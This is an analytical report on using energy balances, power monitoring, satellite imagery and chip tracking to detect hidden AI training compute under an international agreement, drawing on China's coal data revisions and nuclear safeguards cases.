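Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* reports that some of the revised data came out in May 2015 without any announcement, and that the full yearbook followed in August. The revision drew wide attention in November, when the *New York Times* reported it. The Bureau said that the census had captured smaller firms better, but Korsbakken and colleagues point out that it never explained why the change was so large or reached so far back.

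The IEA's before-and-after figures for 2012 allow a closer look at where the missing coal had been:

| China's coal in 2012 (million tonnes) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 3,401 | 3,506 | +105 |
| Supply, after trade and stock changes | 3,686 | 3,917 | +231 |
| Power stations, coke ovens and other conversion | 2,554 | 2,680 | +126 |
| Energy industry's own use | 112 | 139 | +27 |
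| Final use, mostly industry | 748 | 1,031 | +283 |
| Supply minus recorded use | 272 | 68 | −204 |

Recorded use rose by 436 million tonnes. A little under half of that had been counted in the statistical difference, as coal with a known source but no known user. The rest had been missing from both the supply and the consumption figures. An auditor who had treated the whole statistical difference of 272 million tonnes as hidden consumption would have found less than two-thirds of the unrecorded use.

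### The warnings before the census

The best warning was the gap between coal supply and use in China's statistics. Korsbakken and colleagues calculate that it grew quickly after 2010 and reached 274 million tonnes in 2012, more coal than any other country except the United States and India consumed. Hong and colleagues describe an estimate by Liu and colleagues that used production and trade figures instead of reported consumption. It put China's total energy use for 2000–2012 about 10% above the official figures of the time.

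Provincial statistics also suggested that the original national figure was too low. In 2012 the provinces' coal use added up to roughly 4.4 billion tonnes, 24% more than the national figure. Officials attributed the gap to double counting by firms with sites in several provinces. That probably explains some of it, since the revised national figure of 4.12 billion tonnes is lower than the provincial total, but the provincial total was much closer to the revised figure than the original national figure was.

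China had already raised its figures for past coal use after its censuses for 2004 and 2008, the second time by 5% to 10% for most years after 2000. Anyone who knew this could have expected another increase after the next census.

Satellite data had revealed unreported energy use before. Burning fuel releases nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure. In *Verification of energy consumption in China*, Akimoto, Ohara and colleagues compared these measurements with emissions calculated from three official sets of energy statistics. Nitrogen dioxide over the North China Plain rose by about 50% from 1996 to 2002. Emissions calculated from the provincial statistics rose by 25%, from the IEA's by 15%, and from the national statistics by even less. One cause of the gap was that small coal mines the government had ordered to close kept operating without reporting their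 output.

Satellites were less help in detecting the coal that the 2013 census found. In *Multiannual changes of CO2 emissions in China*, Berezin, Konovalov and colleagues (2013) found a clear conflict between satellite data and emission inventories for 1996–2001, but the differences for 2001–2008 were within the possible error of their method. That makes sense because they compared growth rates. If a statistics office leaves out about 13% of coal every year, its growth rate is still nearly right, so satellite measurements of growth would not reveal the omission.

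### How much electricity data centres use

Electricity accounts should be better than coal accounts, because nearly all electricity passes through meters. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why China's figures for natural gas and other non-coal, non-oil energy varied less between data sets. But meters don't record what the power was used for, and statisticians disagree widely about how much of it goes to data centres.

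*Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) reports that published estimates of data centres' worldwide electricity use in 2020 range from 196 to 1,200 TWh. The difference is equivalent to an average of 114,000 MW over the year, nearly 40 times the gap in the world's electricity account for 2012.

Some researchers estimate consumption from the bottom up, multiplying the number of servers by the power each one draws and then by the PUE to allow for cooling. Errors in these inputs also multiply. PUE ranges from about 1.1 at the largest modern sites to over 2.0 at small ones, a factor of 1.8, and if two researchers differ that much in the same direction on all three inputs, their totals will differ about sixfold. Server numbers often come from sales figures, which include machines that sit idle or have left service. Utilization of the working machines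 varies from below 10% to nearly 100%.

Other researchers work from the top down, starting with national or utility totals. Those totals are measured, but official statistics usually put data centres in a broad commercial or communications category, and a server room in an office building often shares the building's meter.

Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing their electricity use, but they mostly don't. Maksimov, in *Information Is Power*, a policy paper that argues for compulsory reporting, cites a 2024 review of 13 large operators. It found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the company. The number of sites is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably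 leaves out many Chinese ones.

This spread matters more for finding hidden computing than the statistical difference does, because a secret data centre that pays its bills leaves no gap in the balance. Its consumption is counted in the commercial or industrial total, and nobody knows to within a factor of two how much of that total to expect from computing.

### Counting mines and data centres

Governments could narrow the range by counting the sites, as the EIA tried to do when it counted 137 American cryptocurrency mines. Those mines would use 90 TWh a year, about 2% of American electricity, if they ran constantly at their estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Their actual use would be lower because mines can switch off when power is expensive, but the count also leaves out any site the agency did not find. In Malaysia, inspectors found thousands of mines that were stealing power,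 which no register would have listed.

In early 2024 the EIA tried to get better data by ordering cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity consumption, using an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public consultation. Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

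The EIA has been more cautious with data centres. In March 2026 it announced a voluntary pilot survey of 196 operators in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, covering energy sources, servers and cooling. After two senators wrote to ask for more, the agency's administrator replied that a second survey would follow and that the results would help shape a compulsory national one. Maksimov notes that this is only a stated intention, with no rule, budget or law behind it. When she wrote, in mid-2026, no American operator had a standard federal duty to report its data centres' power use.

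Since 2024 the European Union has required data centres of 500 kW or more to report their total energy use, share of renewable energy and cooling efficiency. A site just below the limit could power about 380 H100s without reporting anything, while the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of more than 16. Wang and colleagues point out that operators report after the fact, often in coarse categories, and that nothing links the reports to the sites' electricity meters. They propose registering each site together with its metered readings, so that an auditor could compare the two.

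Wang and colleagues also propose using software to identify unregistered data centres by their steady load. They cite studies in which such programs correctly distinguished data centres from other buildings more than 85% to 90% of the time. The base-rate problem that affects searches for theft applies here too. Among a million buildings that include 1,000 data centres, a program that correctly classified 90% of data centres and 90% of other buildings would flag about 100,800 buildings, of which 900 would be data centres.

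### What a national gap can reveal

Suppose a country supplies 4,000 TWh a year and loses 5% of it, or 200 TWh, in its wires. If its engineers know those losses to within 10%, the balance has a standard deviation of at least 20 TWh, and meter errors would add to this. Assume also that the errors are normally distributed and that the compilers do not adjust the figures to close the gap in the balance.

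The auditor wants to know how much more likely an observed gap is if somebody is hiding a load than if nobody is. If *x* is the observed gap and *d* is the energy the hidden load would add, the ratio of the two probabilities is

exp((*x* × *d* − *d*²/2) / σ²)

A ratio of 1 means that the gap provides no evidence either way. For three sizes of hidden load, the ratios are:

| Observed gap | 380 MW for 100 days | 1,000 MW all year | 10,000 MW all year |
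|---|---|---|---|
| 0 TWh | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00007 |
| 40 TWh (1% of supply) | 1.09 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| 80 TWh (2% of supply) | 1.20 | 5.2 | 2,800 |

The first load is a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the largest limit in any of the proposals. It uses 0.9 TWh, so no plausible gap is much evidence for or against it. An auditor who thought there was a 1% chance of a hidden 1,000 MW load would raise that estimate only to about 2% after seeing a gap of 1%. The same gap would slightly lower the estimated chance of a hidden 10,000 MW load, which would usually cause a much bigger gap.

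The minimum detectable diversion is 3.29 × 20 TWh, or 66 TWh. That is 7,500 MW running all year, enough to power 5.8 million H100s and about 20 times the power of the 10²⁷ run.

Compilers' adjustments make a balanced account much weaker evidence against a hidden load. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the statistical office would absorb any gap into another line of the account. The probability of a published gap within 5 TWh of zero is then about 36% if nobody is hiding anything and 20% if somebody is hiding 10,000 MW. A near-perfect balance therefore cuts the odds of such a load by less than half, whereas without the adjustments it would seem to rule the load out almost completely.

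Large gaps are also weaker evidence than the table implies, because large errors are more common in practice than a normal distribution predicts. China's 7.4% coal gap would be about 15σ in this model, but it arose because a survey had overlooked small factories. An auditor who saw such a gap elsewhere should suspect the survey first.

An auditor could look for sudden changes instead, since an error that stays the same each year drops out of the growth rate. Korsbakken and colleagues found that later revisions to China's yearly growth in coal energy between 2001 and 2013 had a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points. By the usual 3.29σ rule, new consumption would have to reach about 3% of the country's coal to stand out, enough to generate some 32,000 MW. Revisions can also create false jumps. The IEA initially corrected China's figures only from 2011 onwards, so for several months its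 tables showed a break between 2010 and 2011 that did not reflect a change in coal use.

These limits apply only to power whose generation is recorded but whose use is not. The national gap does not limit the possible size of a load whose electricity is billed, or of one that burns fuel recorded as neither supply nor use.

The government that compiles the statistics might also be hiding the load. Hong and colleagues note that China's revisions after the 2008 census brought the country closer to its energy-saving targets, and they list this among the signs that officials may have altered the data. Trading partners' records offer an outside check on imported fuel and power. But countries' electricity trade figures for 2013 disagreed by 35 TWh in total, so this check could miss thousands of megawatts.

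## From an unexplained gap to a finding of hidden computing

When the unexplained gap in an energy balance exceeds the alarm threshold, the auditor still has to find its cause. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar alarms for decades, and some took years to resolve.

### Plutonium missing from the accounts

In 1988 a plant at Tokai in Japan began making reactor fuel that contains plutonium. Its operator, PNC, soon noticed an unusual amount of powder sticking to the insides of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. PNC and experts from Los Alamos built an instrument to measure the powder in place, with an uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994, Lyman recounts, the plant had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Fifteen percent of that is about 10 kg, more than one significant quantity (8 kg). So even if all the missing plutonium seemed to be in the gloveboxes,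 the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that someone had taken enough for a bomb.

The agency wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the powder and analyse it chemically. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington organisation, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, cleaned out the old gloveboxes and installed new ones, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996, more than two years after the discrepancy became public, PNC announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for, an amount that could still have exceeded one significant quantity.

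Tokai also had a reprocessing plant, which extracted plutonium from used fuel. In January 2003 Japan admitted that since 1977 this plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained, a shortfall of nearly 3%. A few months later Japan revised the figure to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg of the difference to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which turns one form of plutonium into americium. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. A 10% error in the liquid waste figure alone would exceed a significant quantity, and the remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities.

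At Britain's THORP plant, plutonium really had escaped, from a pipe that began to leak in mid-2004 beside one of the tanks where staff measured incoming material. The pipe eventually spilled 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the accounting staff were the first to notice, in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. The plant took another month to confirm the leak.

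The leak of 190 kg over nine months averaged 21 kg a month. Euratom, the European agency that inspected THORP, was supposed to detect a loss of 8 kg within one month. It had the operator's accounts and its own data from the plant, but Lyman found no sign that its inspectors noticed the leak sooner than the staff did.

None of these investigations found a theft. Confirming the leak at THORP took only a month because the operator wanted to find the cause and was able to look for it. At the Tokai fuel plant, inspectors knew which measurement would resolve the discrepancy but needed PNC's agreement to make it. Lyman also blames the agency's reluctance to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations.

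### Working through an alarm

An auditor can save time and money by starting with the checks that need the least cooperation. That means first rechecking the records, then recalibrating the instruments, measuring again with independent equipment, and finally inspecting the sites still under suspicion.

Suppose the invented town's balance shows a gap of 700 MWh in one month, more than twice the alarm threshold of 329 MWh. The utility's clerks find that a factory's meter sent no readings for six days, which left about 250 MWh out of the recorded use. Adding that energy reduces the gap to about 450 MWh.

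Engineers then test the substation's instruments and find that they read 0.3% high. That accounts for another 108 MWh and leaves 342 MWh. If the test also cuts the uncertainty of the substation's metering from 72 to 20 MWh, σ falls from 200 to 188 MWh and the alarm threshold falls to 309 MWh. The remaining gap is still large enough to investigate.

Next, the utility fits temporary meters to the lines leaving the substation. These meters can detect only a load that is still running. If they trace the gap to one line, inspectors can visit the customers along it. They would look for a steady load of about 0.48 MW, enough for some 365 H100s. A run of 10²⁴ operations over 100 days would need about 290 H100s.

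Every correction in this example made the gap smaller, as did all three of Japan's corrections at the reprocessing plant. This pattern should make an auditor suspicious, because people trying to explain a shortfall look for errors that would cause one and tend to stop once it has disappeared. They would be unlikely to discover an error that hides missing power, such as the utility billing another factory twice. An auditor can reduce this bias by listing the checks before the alarm and completing all of them, whatever the first few show.

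An auditor has little time to do all this during a hidden training run. If a 100-day run starts at a random point in the month, the first balance to cover a full month of it closes about 45 days after the start, on average. If the utility then needs 10 days to collect the readings, the auditor has about 45 days left to find the chips before the run ends. An investigation as quick as the one at THORP would finish in that time, but the dispute over Tokai's gloveboxes took long enough to settle that a violator could have completed seven consecutive runs.

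Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how the time available to respond to cheating changes during an agreement. The paper uses Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China pause frontier AI development while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a country that starts six months behind and cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up with a rival that has paused. If it starts cheating two years into the pause, it needs only 5.7 months, because both countries have kept adding chips. Time spent confirming the violation reduces the time left to respond, so a two-year dispute would take too long even if the cheating began on the first day.

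An auditor who needs an answer quickly could send inspectors while clerks are still checking the records. This would waste more visits, since many alarms turn out to be clerical errors, but it might be justified when the gap is large enough to have powered a prohibited run.

### Loads that resemble a data centre

Inspectors who have traced a gap to one customer still have to find out what the power is for. They face the same question when a paying customer's steady load doesn't fit its declared business. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes of data centre with the ordinary customers they resemble:

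| Steady load | Data centres at least this large, worldwide | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone |

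Inspectors can visit every candidate only if there are few enough. If a team needed two days at each site, ten teams could visit 1,325 data centres in 265 working days, a little over a year. Visiting 30,000 would take them 24 years. At 100 kW, the candidates would include a million commercial customers, and visiting them would take 800 years.

Cooling equipment helps distinguish larger data centres from nearby buildings. A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres but typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. At 1 MW, data centres more often use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 kW, they can use packaged air conditioners, which 43% of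 American commercial buildings have.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most data centres of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW by their estimate) if the owners did not try to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. If an owner does try to hide a site, they say, nobody can fully rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, and 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 290 days.

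The 10 MW limit for satellite images comes from a single study. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres, and it found every one above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that his result shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest size investigators could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

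Four misses are weak evidence that smaller sites are undetectable. A method that detects half of such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's detection limit could be anywhere in that range. A 10²⁵ FLOP training run on H100s over 100 days would draw 3.8 MW, near the bottom of the range.

Entering the building would settle most doubts, since the server racks in a large data centre are easy to see, but inspectors need a right to enter. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which member states can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host may not refuse.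 No state has used this right, so it is unclear how well it would work in a serious dispute.

### Power monitoring and chip counting

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals. All of them would track chips by registering their locations, monitoring production, or both, but three leave out power monitoring. Baker and colleagues, for example, would look for undeclared clusters using inspections, satellite images, public sources and records from companies that supply data centres with specialised parts.

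Supporters of power monitoring argue that it would be easier to agree on than other kinds of surveillance. Electricity data are less sensitive than most intelligence, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so governments could share them more readily. The data are also fairly cheap, since utilities already collect meter readings for billing. Very large sites need transmission lines that satellites can see, and a country would struggle to bury new ones unnoticed, according to the paper, because the digging would be slow and visible.

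Analysts disagree about how much cooperation the method needs. Wasil and colleagues class it among the methods a country can use without another's consent, because spies could obtain grid data. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy use and suspected the growth figures were too high. Koopmanschap and Barten think power monitoring needs help from utilities, and a hostile government could refuse it. A national total might be enough to check growth figures, but finding a 10 MW site requires readings for individual customers.

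Koopmanschap and Barten also value power data as a check that is independent of satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary from above might still use a suspicious amount of electricity. Suppose images and power records each wrongly flag 2% of a million ordinary buildings. If the mistakes were unrelated, only 400 buildings would appear on both lists. But both methods could flag a hospital with a large chiller plant, because it also has a large, steady load. If power records flagged half of the buildings that the images had flagged, inspectors would have 10,000 to visit. Combining the two methods is therefore useful, but it probably rules out fewer buildings than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

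Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips. They argue that a violator with enough chips could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, and that a government could easily afford the 30% higher cost of training that way. Each site would draw only about 6 MW. Inspecting data centres would also be an indirect way to regulate AI, because in 2024 more than 80% of their power went to work other than AI, and some of them run classified government networks. AI companies have since built many more data centres, so the non-AI share has probably fallen.

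They also argue that the chips come from a narrow supply chain, with fewer than 20 factories able to make them. Because chips can be counted, unlike electricity, inspectors could log each one as it left the factory and follow it to a monitored site. Auditing chips this way would catch a country that generated its power off the grid, which an audit of the grid would miss.

Aaron Scher co-wrote both this argument and the draft agreement that includes power monitoring, so the two positions are closer than they may seem. The draft agreement's ratings show how he and his colleagues divide the work when one country checks another:

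| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Days to reach 10²⁴ operations at full speed | Power monitoring | Satellite and aerial images | Supply-chain tracking | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 | no use listed | somewhat useful | very useful | very useful |
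| 100 | 117 | no use listed | no use listed | very useful | very useful |
| 16 | 731 | no use listed | no use listed | very useful | somewhat useful |

Power monitoring is no longer rated effective once a cluster shrinks to somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 chips. These ratings are the drafters' judgements rather than test results, but they fit the figures from Koopmanschap and Barten. At 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100s would need 29 days for a run of 10²⁴ operations, so the run could finish before the utility closed its monthly balance.

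Restrictions on research are even harder to check by power use. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify them does not include monitoring the grid. It cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s draw about 10 kW.

Chip counting is also limited because it starts late, after companies have already sold millions of chips without a register. Epoch AI knows who owns most of the leading chips, but it has located the buildings housing only about 15% of them, or some three million. That survey looked only for large sites, so a wider search should find more. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that it will miss some obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing.

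Smuggled chips are also missing from the records. The draft agreement estimates that smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to one million H100s into China, which would together take 130 to 1,300 MW to run. No new register of factory output would include those chips, but power monitoring could help to find them if they are in large clusters on the grid.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went straight to a monitored site, investigators would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Power records would be most useful then, so the parties could collect several years of past meter readings before the agreement took effect and compare them with the declared data centres.

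## How the undetectable amount grows with total energy use

Past meter readings become less useful as a baseline the longer an agreement lasts, because electricity use keeps rising. The error in an energy balance grows with electricity use, so an auditor with the same percentage accuracy will miss more megawatts. Chips are also becoming more efficient, so the same prohibited run needs fewer megawatts each year.

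### Why adding meters stops helping

The meter formula for *N* equal meters with a combined flow *T* was

σ = *T* × √(*r*²/*N* + *s*²)

where *r* is the error each meter has on its own and *s* is the error they all share. A larger grid usually has more meters. If each meter measures the same flow *q* however large the grid becomes, then *N* = *T*/*q*, and the minimum detectable diversion is

*D* = 3.29 × √(*r*²*qT* + *s*²*T*²)

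With no shared error, *D* would grow as the square root of the flow, so a grid 100 times larger could hide only ten times as much. With only shared error, *D* would be 3.29*sT*, and the larger grid could hide 100 times as much. Dividing by *T* gives the undetectable share,

*D*/*T* = 3.29 × √(*r*²*q*/*T* + *s*²)

which falls towards 3.29*s* as the grid grows but never goes below it.

Take *r* = 0.5%, *s* = 0.1% and meters that each measure 1 MW:

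| Total flow | Meters | *D* from the meters' own errors | *D* from the shared error | *D* from both | Share of flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 1 | 0.016 MW | 0.003 MW | 0.017 MW | 1.7% |
| 100 MW | 100 | 0.16 MW | 0.33 MW | 0.37 MW | 0.37% |
| 10,000 MW | 10,000 | 1.6 MW | 33 MW | 33 MW | 0.33% |
| 1,000,000 MW | 1,000,000 | 16 MW | 3,290 MW | 3,290 MW | 0.33% |

The two kinds of error contribute equally at 25 meters. By 10,000 meters the undetectable share has reached its floor of about 0.33%, and removing every meter's individual error would lower *D* by only about 40 kW, enough to run about 30 H100s.

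An error in the loss estimate can also be a shared error, since engineers tend to use the same method and assumptions everywhere. On the 10 GW network, a 10% uncertainty in the losses amounted to 0.5% of supply. This uncertainty alone sets a floor of 1.6% of supply on the undetectable amount, five times the floor from the meters in this example.

"Undetectable" is shorthand here for smaller than *D*, since the test would still catch some of these diversions.

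### From one site to the whole world

The table below shows how much undetectable shares of 0.1%, 1% and 3% amount to at different scales. A share of 0.1% requires a shared error of 0.03%, which is smaller than a full set of class 0.1 instruments would give. The 1 GW campus came fairly close to 1%, and a network whose engineers know its losses only to within a fifth would be slightly above 3%.

Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* reports that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total. This implies a total of about 27,700 TWh, an average of 3,160 GW. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in world electricity use at 3% in 2025, which brings the average to about 3,250 GW. This estimate could be off by about 3% either way because the 1.5% figure is rounded.

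| Flow | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | Operations that 1% could perform in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW site | 0.1 MW (77 H100s) | 1 MW (770) | 3 MW (2,300) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 GW campus | 1 MW (770) | 10 MW (7,700) | 30 MW (23,000) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| National grid, 4,000 TWh a year | 460 MW (350,000) | 4,600 MW (3.5 million) | 13,700 MW (10.5 million) | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| World, 3,250 GW | 3,250 MW (2.5 million) | 32,500 MW (25 million) | 97,500 MW (75 million) | 8.6 × 10²⁸ |
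| 100 times the world's current use | 325,000 MW (250 million) | 3.25 million MW (2.5 billion) | 9.75 million MW (7.5 billion) | 8.6 × 10³⁰ |

One percent of the 100 MW site's power would be enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁴ operations on H100s, but not for a run ten times larger. Even 0.1% of the national grid's power would be enough for a run of 10²⁷ operations.

A 1% error in the world's total electricity use would be larger than the whole AI industry's use was until recently. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres had a combined power capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If the world used 100 times as much electricity as it does now, 1% of the total would equal all the electricity it uses today.

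At 3% growth a year, electricity use would take about 156 years to multiply by 100, as in the last row. Data centres' own use grew by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA, and at that rate would multiply by 100 in about 29 years. The faster rate is the relevant one for an auditor whose balance covers only declared data centres.

### The trend in computing per watt

If total energy use grows 3% a year, the undetectable amount rises by about a third over a decade. Better chips could reduce the power needed for a significant amount of computing by a much larger factor. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves 1.6-fold each year, which would compound to about 110-fold in ten years.

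Other estimates of how fast hardware efficiency improves vary widely. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a 1.4-fold improvement a year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of storing AI-generated content, finds that the energy data-centre chips need per operation has fallen by 31% a year for 16-bit numbers and by 42% a year at the lowest precision each chip supports. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite a slower trend for 32-bit numbers, with efficiency doubling about every 2.7 years.

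| Trend | Gain per year | Gain over ten years | Power for a 100-day run of 10²⁵ operations, with chips ten years newer than the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, cited by Ho and colleagues | 1.29-fold | 13-fold | 290 kW |
| Epoch AI | 1.4-fold | 29-fold | 130 kW |
| 16-bit, *To Store or To Regenerate?* | 1.45-fold | 41-fold | 92 kW |
| Cited by Scher and Thiergart | 1.6-fold | 110-fold | 34 kW |
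| Lowest precision, *To Store or To Regenerate?* | 1.72-fold | 230-fold | 16 kW |

These figures assume that the rest of the server improves as fast as the chip. The H100 dates from 2022, so chips ten years newer would arrive around 2032.

The faster trends may not last. Part of the gain at the lowest precision comes from switching to numbers with fewer bits, and chips can't go far below four. The 16-bit trend may also have slowed. The figures in *To Store or To Regenerate?* show energy per operation falling 11-fold between the leading Nvidia chips of 2016 and 2020, but only 2.9-fold between those of 2020 and 2024. At the later pace, it would fall about 14-fold in a decade, though three chips are little evidence of a trend.

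Physics also limits how efficient chips can become. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times better than the processors of 2023. Much of a chip's energy goes into charging the wires that carry data across it, and the energy needed per centimetre of wire has barely fallen in the last decade or two. If efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, chips would reach the estimated limit in about 11 years. Ho and colleagues intend the estimate to be accurate only to an order of magnitude, and if the true limit were ten times lower, chips would reach it in about six years.

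A 110-fold gain over a decade is therefore possible but optimistic, and a gain of 13-fold to 40-fold fits recent chips better. Even a 13-fold gain would shrink the significant power far more than growing electricity use would raise the undetectable amount.

Better algorithms could shrink it even faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls, and all are around three- or fourfold a year. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's estimate is for training, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was guessing, and the third estimate is based on the falling prices of AI models.

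If the estimated threefold annual gain is right, combining it with a 1.6-fold annual hardware gain would reduce the power needed for a given capability by a factor of 110 in three years, instead of the ten years it would take with hardware gains alone.

### Reducing the shared error

Utilities could lower the floor of 3.29*s* by calibrating their meters better, which would reduce the shared error. To detect a 100-day run of 10²⁵ operations on the 1 GW campus, the auditor needs a balance with a standard deviation of about 0.11%. If the run needed only 34 kW, the standard deviation would have to fall to 0.001%. NIST's laboratory system is more accurate than that, but no substation equipment is nearly as accurate.

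Making the meters' errors independent would improve detection more than making each meter slightly more accurate. The variance formula in Sandia National Laboratories' documentation treats the systematic error at each location as unrelated to the errors elsewhere, so the minimum detectable share of the flow keeps falling as meters are added. With 10,000 meters, that share would be 0.017%, compared with 0.33% for meters with a shared error. An auditor who applied the formula to meters with a shared error would overestimate the test's sensitivity about 20-fold.

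The mistake would be hard to notice by comparing a few meters, because in the example the shared error gives any two meters' errors a correlation of only about 4%. If a laboratory tested a random sample of 2,500 of the 10,000 meters against an independent standard, their average error would give the shared error to within about 0.01%. Correcting for it would lower the floor to roughly 0.04%, as long as the laboratory's standard was accurate enough.

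Line losses are harder to correct this way, because nobody can test a grid's wires in a laboratory, and metering both ends of an efficient line is usually too imprecise to measure the loss.

### Many local balances

The scaling argument also assumes that the auditor draws up a single balance for the whole system. The 4,000 TWh national grid could instead be divided into about 9,100 areas, each like the invented town, with a 50 MW supply and a σ of 200 MWh a month, or 0.28 MW.

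Testing all the areas at once requires a modestly higher alarm threshold. If the auditor limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, the minimum detectable diversion in a single area rises from 3.29σ to 6.0σ, or from 0.9 to 1.7 MW. If the areas' errors were entirely shared, the minimum for a single national balance would be 8,350 MW, about 5,000 times the 1.7 MW for a single area.

The correction also grows very slowly. Dividing the whole world into areas of this size would take 65,000 of them and raise the minimum detectable amount to 1.8 MW. At 100 times the world's current use, there would be 6.5 million areas, and the minimum would be 2.0 MW. A tap in one town would therefore be almost as easy to detect in a much larger energy system, provided that utilities kept adding metered substations. If the same substations instead carried 100 times more power, the undetectable amount in each would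 also rise 100-fold.

These thresholds lie more than four standard deviations from zero, where the normal distribution is unreliable, so the auditor would have to set them from past records. Accepting more false alarms would slightly reduce the amount that goes undetected. An auditor who could investigate ten false alarms a month across the 9,100 areas could detect 1.3 MW in one of them.

Local balances also let the auditor remove part of the shared error. If every town's gap is 0.3% larger than expected, a common flaw in the meters or the loss formula is a more likely cause than simultaneous theft in 9,100 towns. The auditor can subtract the average gap from each town's gap and look for towns that still stand out. In the invented town, most of σ came from the loss estimate. If that error were identical everywhere, subtracting it would roughly halve σ.

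The subtraction would also remove a diversion spread evenly over all the towns. Avenhaus and Jaech showed that no set of local tests can guarantee better detection of such a diversion than a test of the total, so the scaling argument holds for diversions spread thinly enough.

### Concentrated clusters and distributed training

Most hidden clusters would be geographically concentrated. A 3.8 MW cluster is about 0.0008% of the national grid's flow, but 7.6% of the town's and 38% of the flow on a 10 MW feeder. Detection depends on the smallest metered flow that includes the cluster, and that flow need not grow when the world uses more electricity.

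Training across several sites weakens this reply. Scher and Thiergart expect it to let groups of about 5,000 chips in different data centres complete a large run together. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Distributed training may become common for reasons unrelated to hiding computation. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) expects that training a leading model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can generate. Companies could therefore link several data centres with fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI has described a 10 GW run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but thinks developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first.

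Those examples use far too few sites to avoid detection in local energy balances. A dozen sites sharing 10 GW would draw about 830 MW each. Even one of Scher and Thiergart's groups of 5,000 H100s, at 6.5 MW, would add more than 23σ to a town's monthly balance if its operator took the power before the meter.

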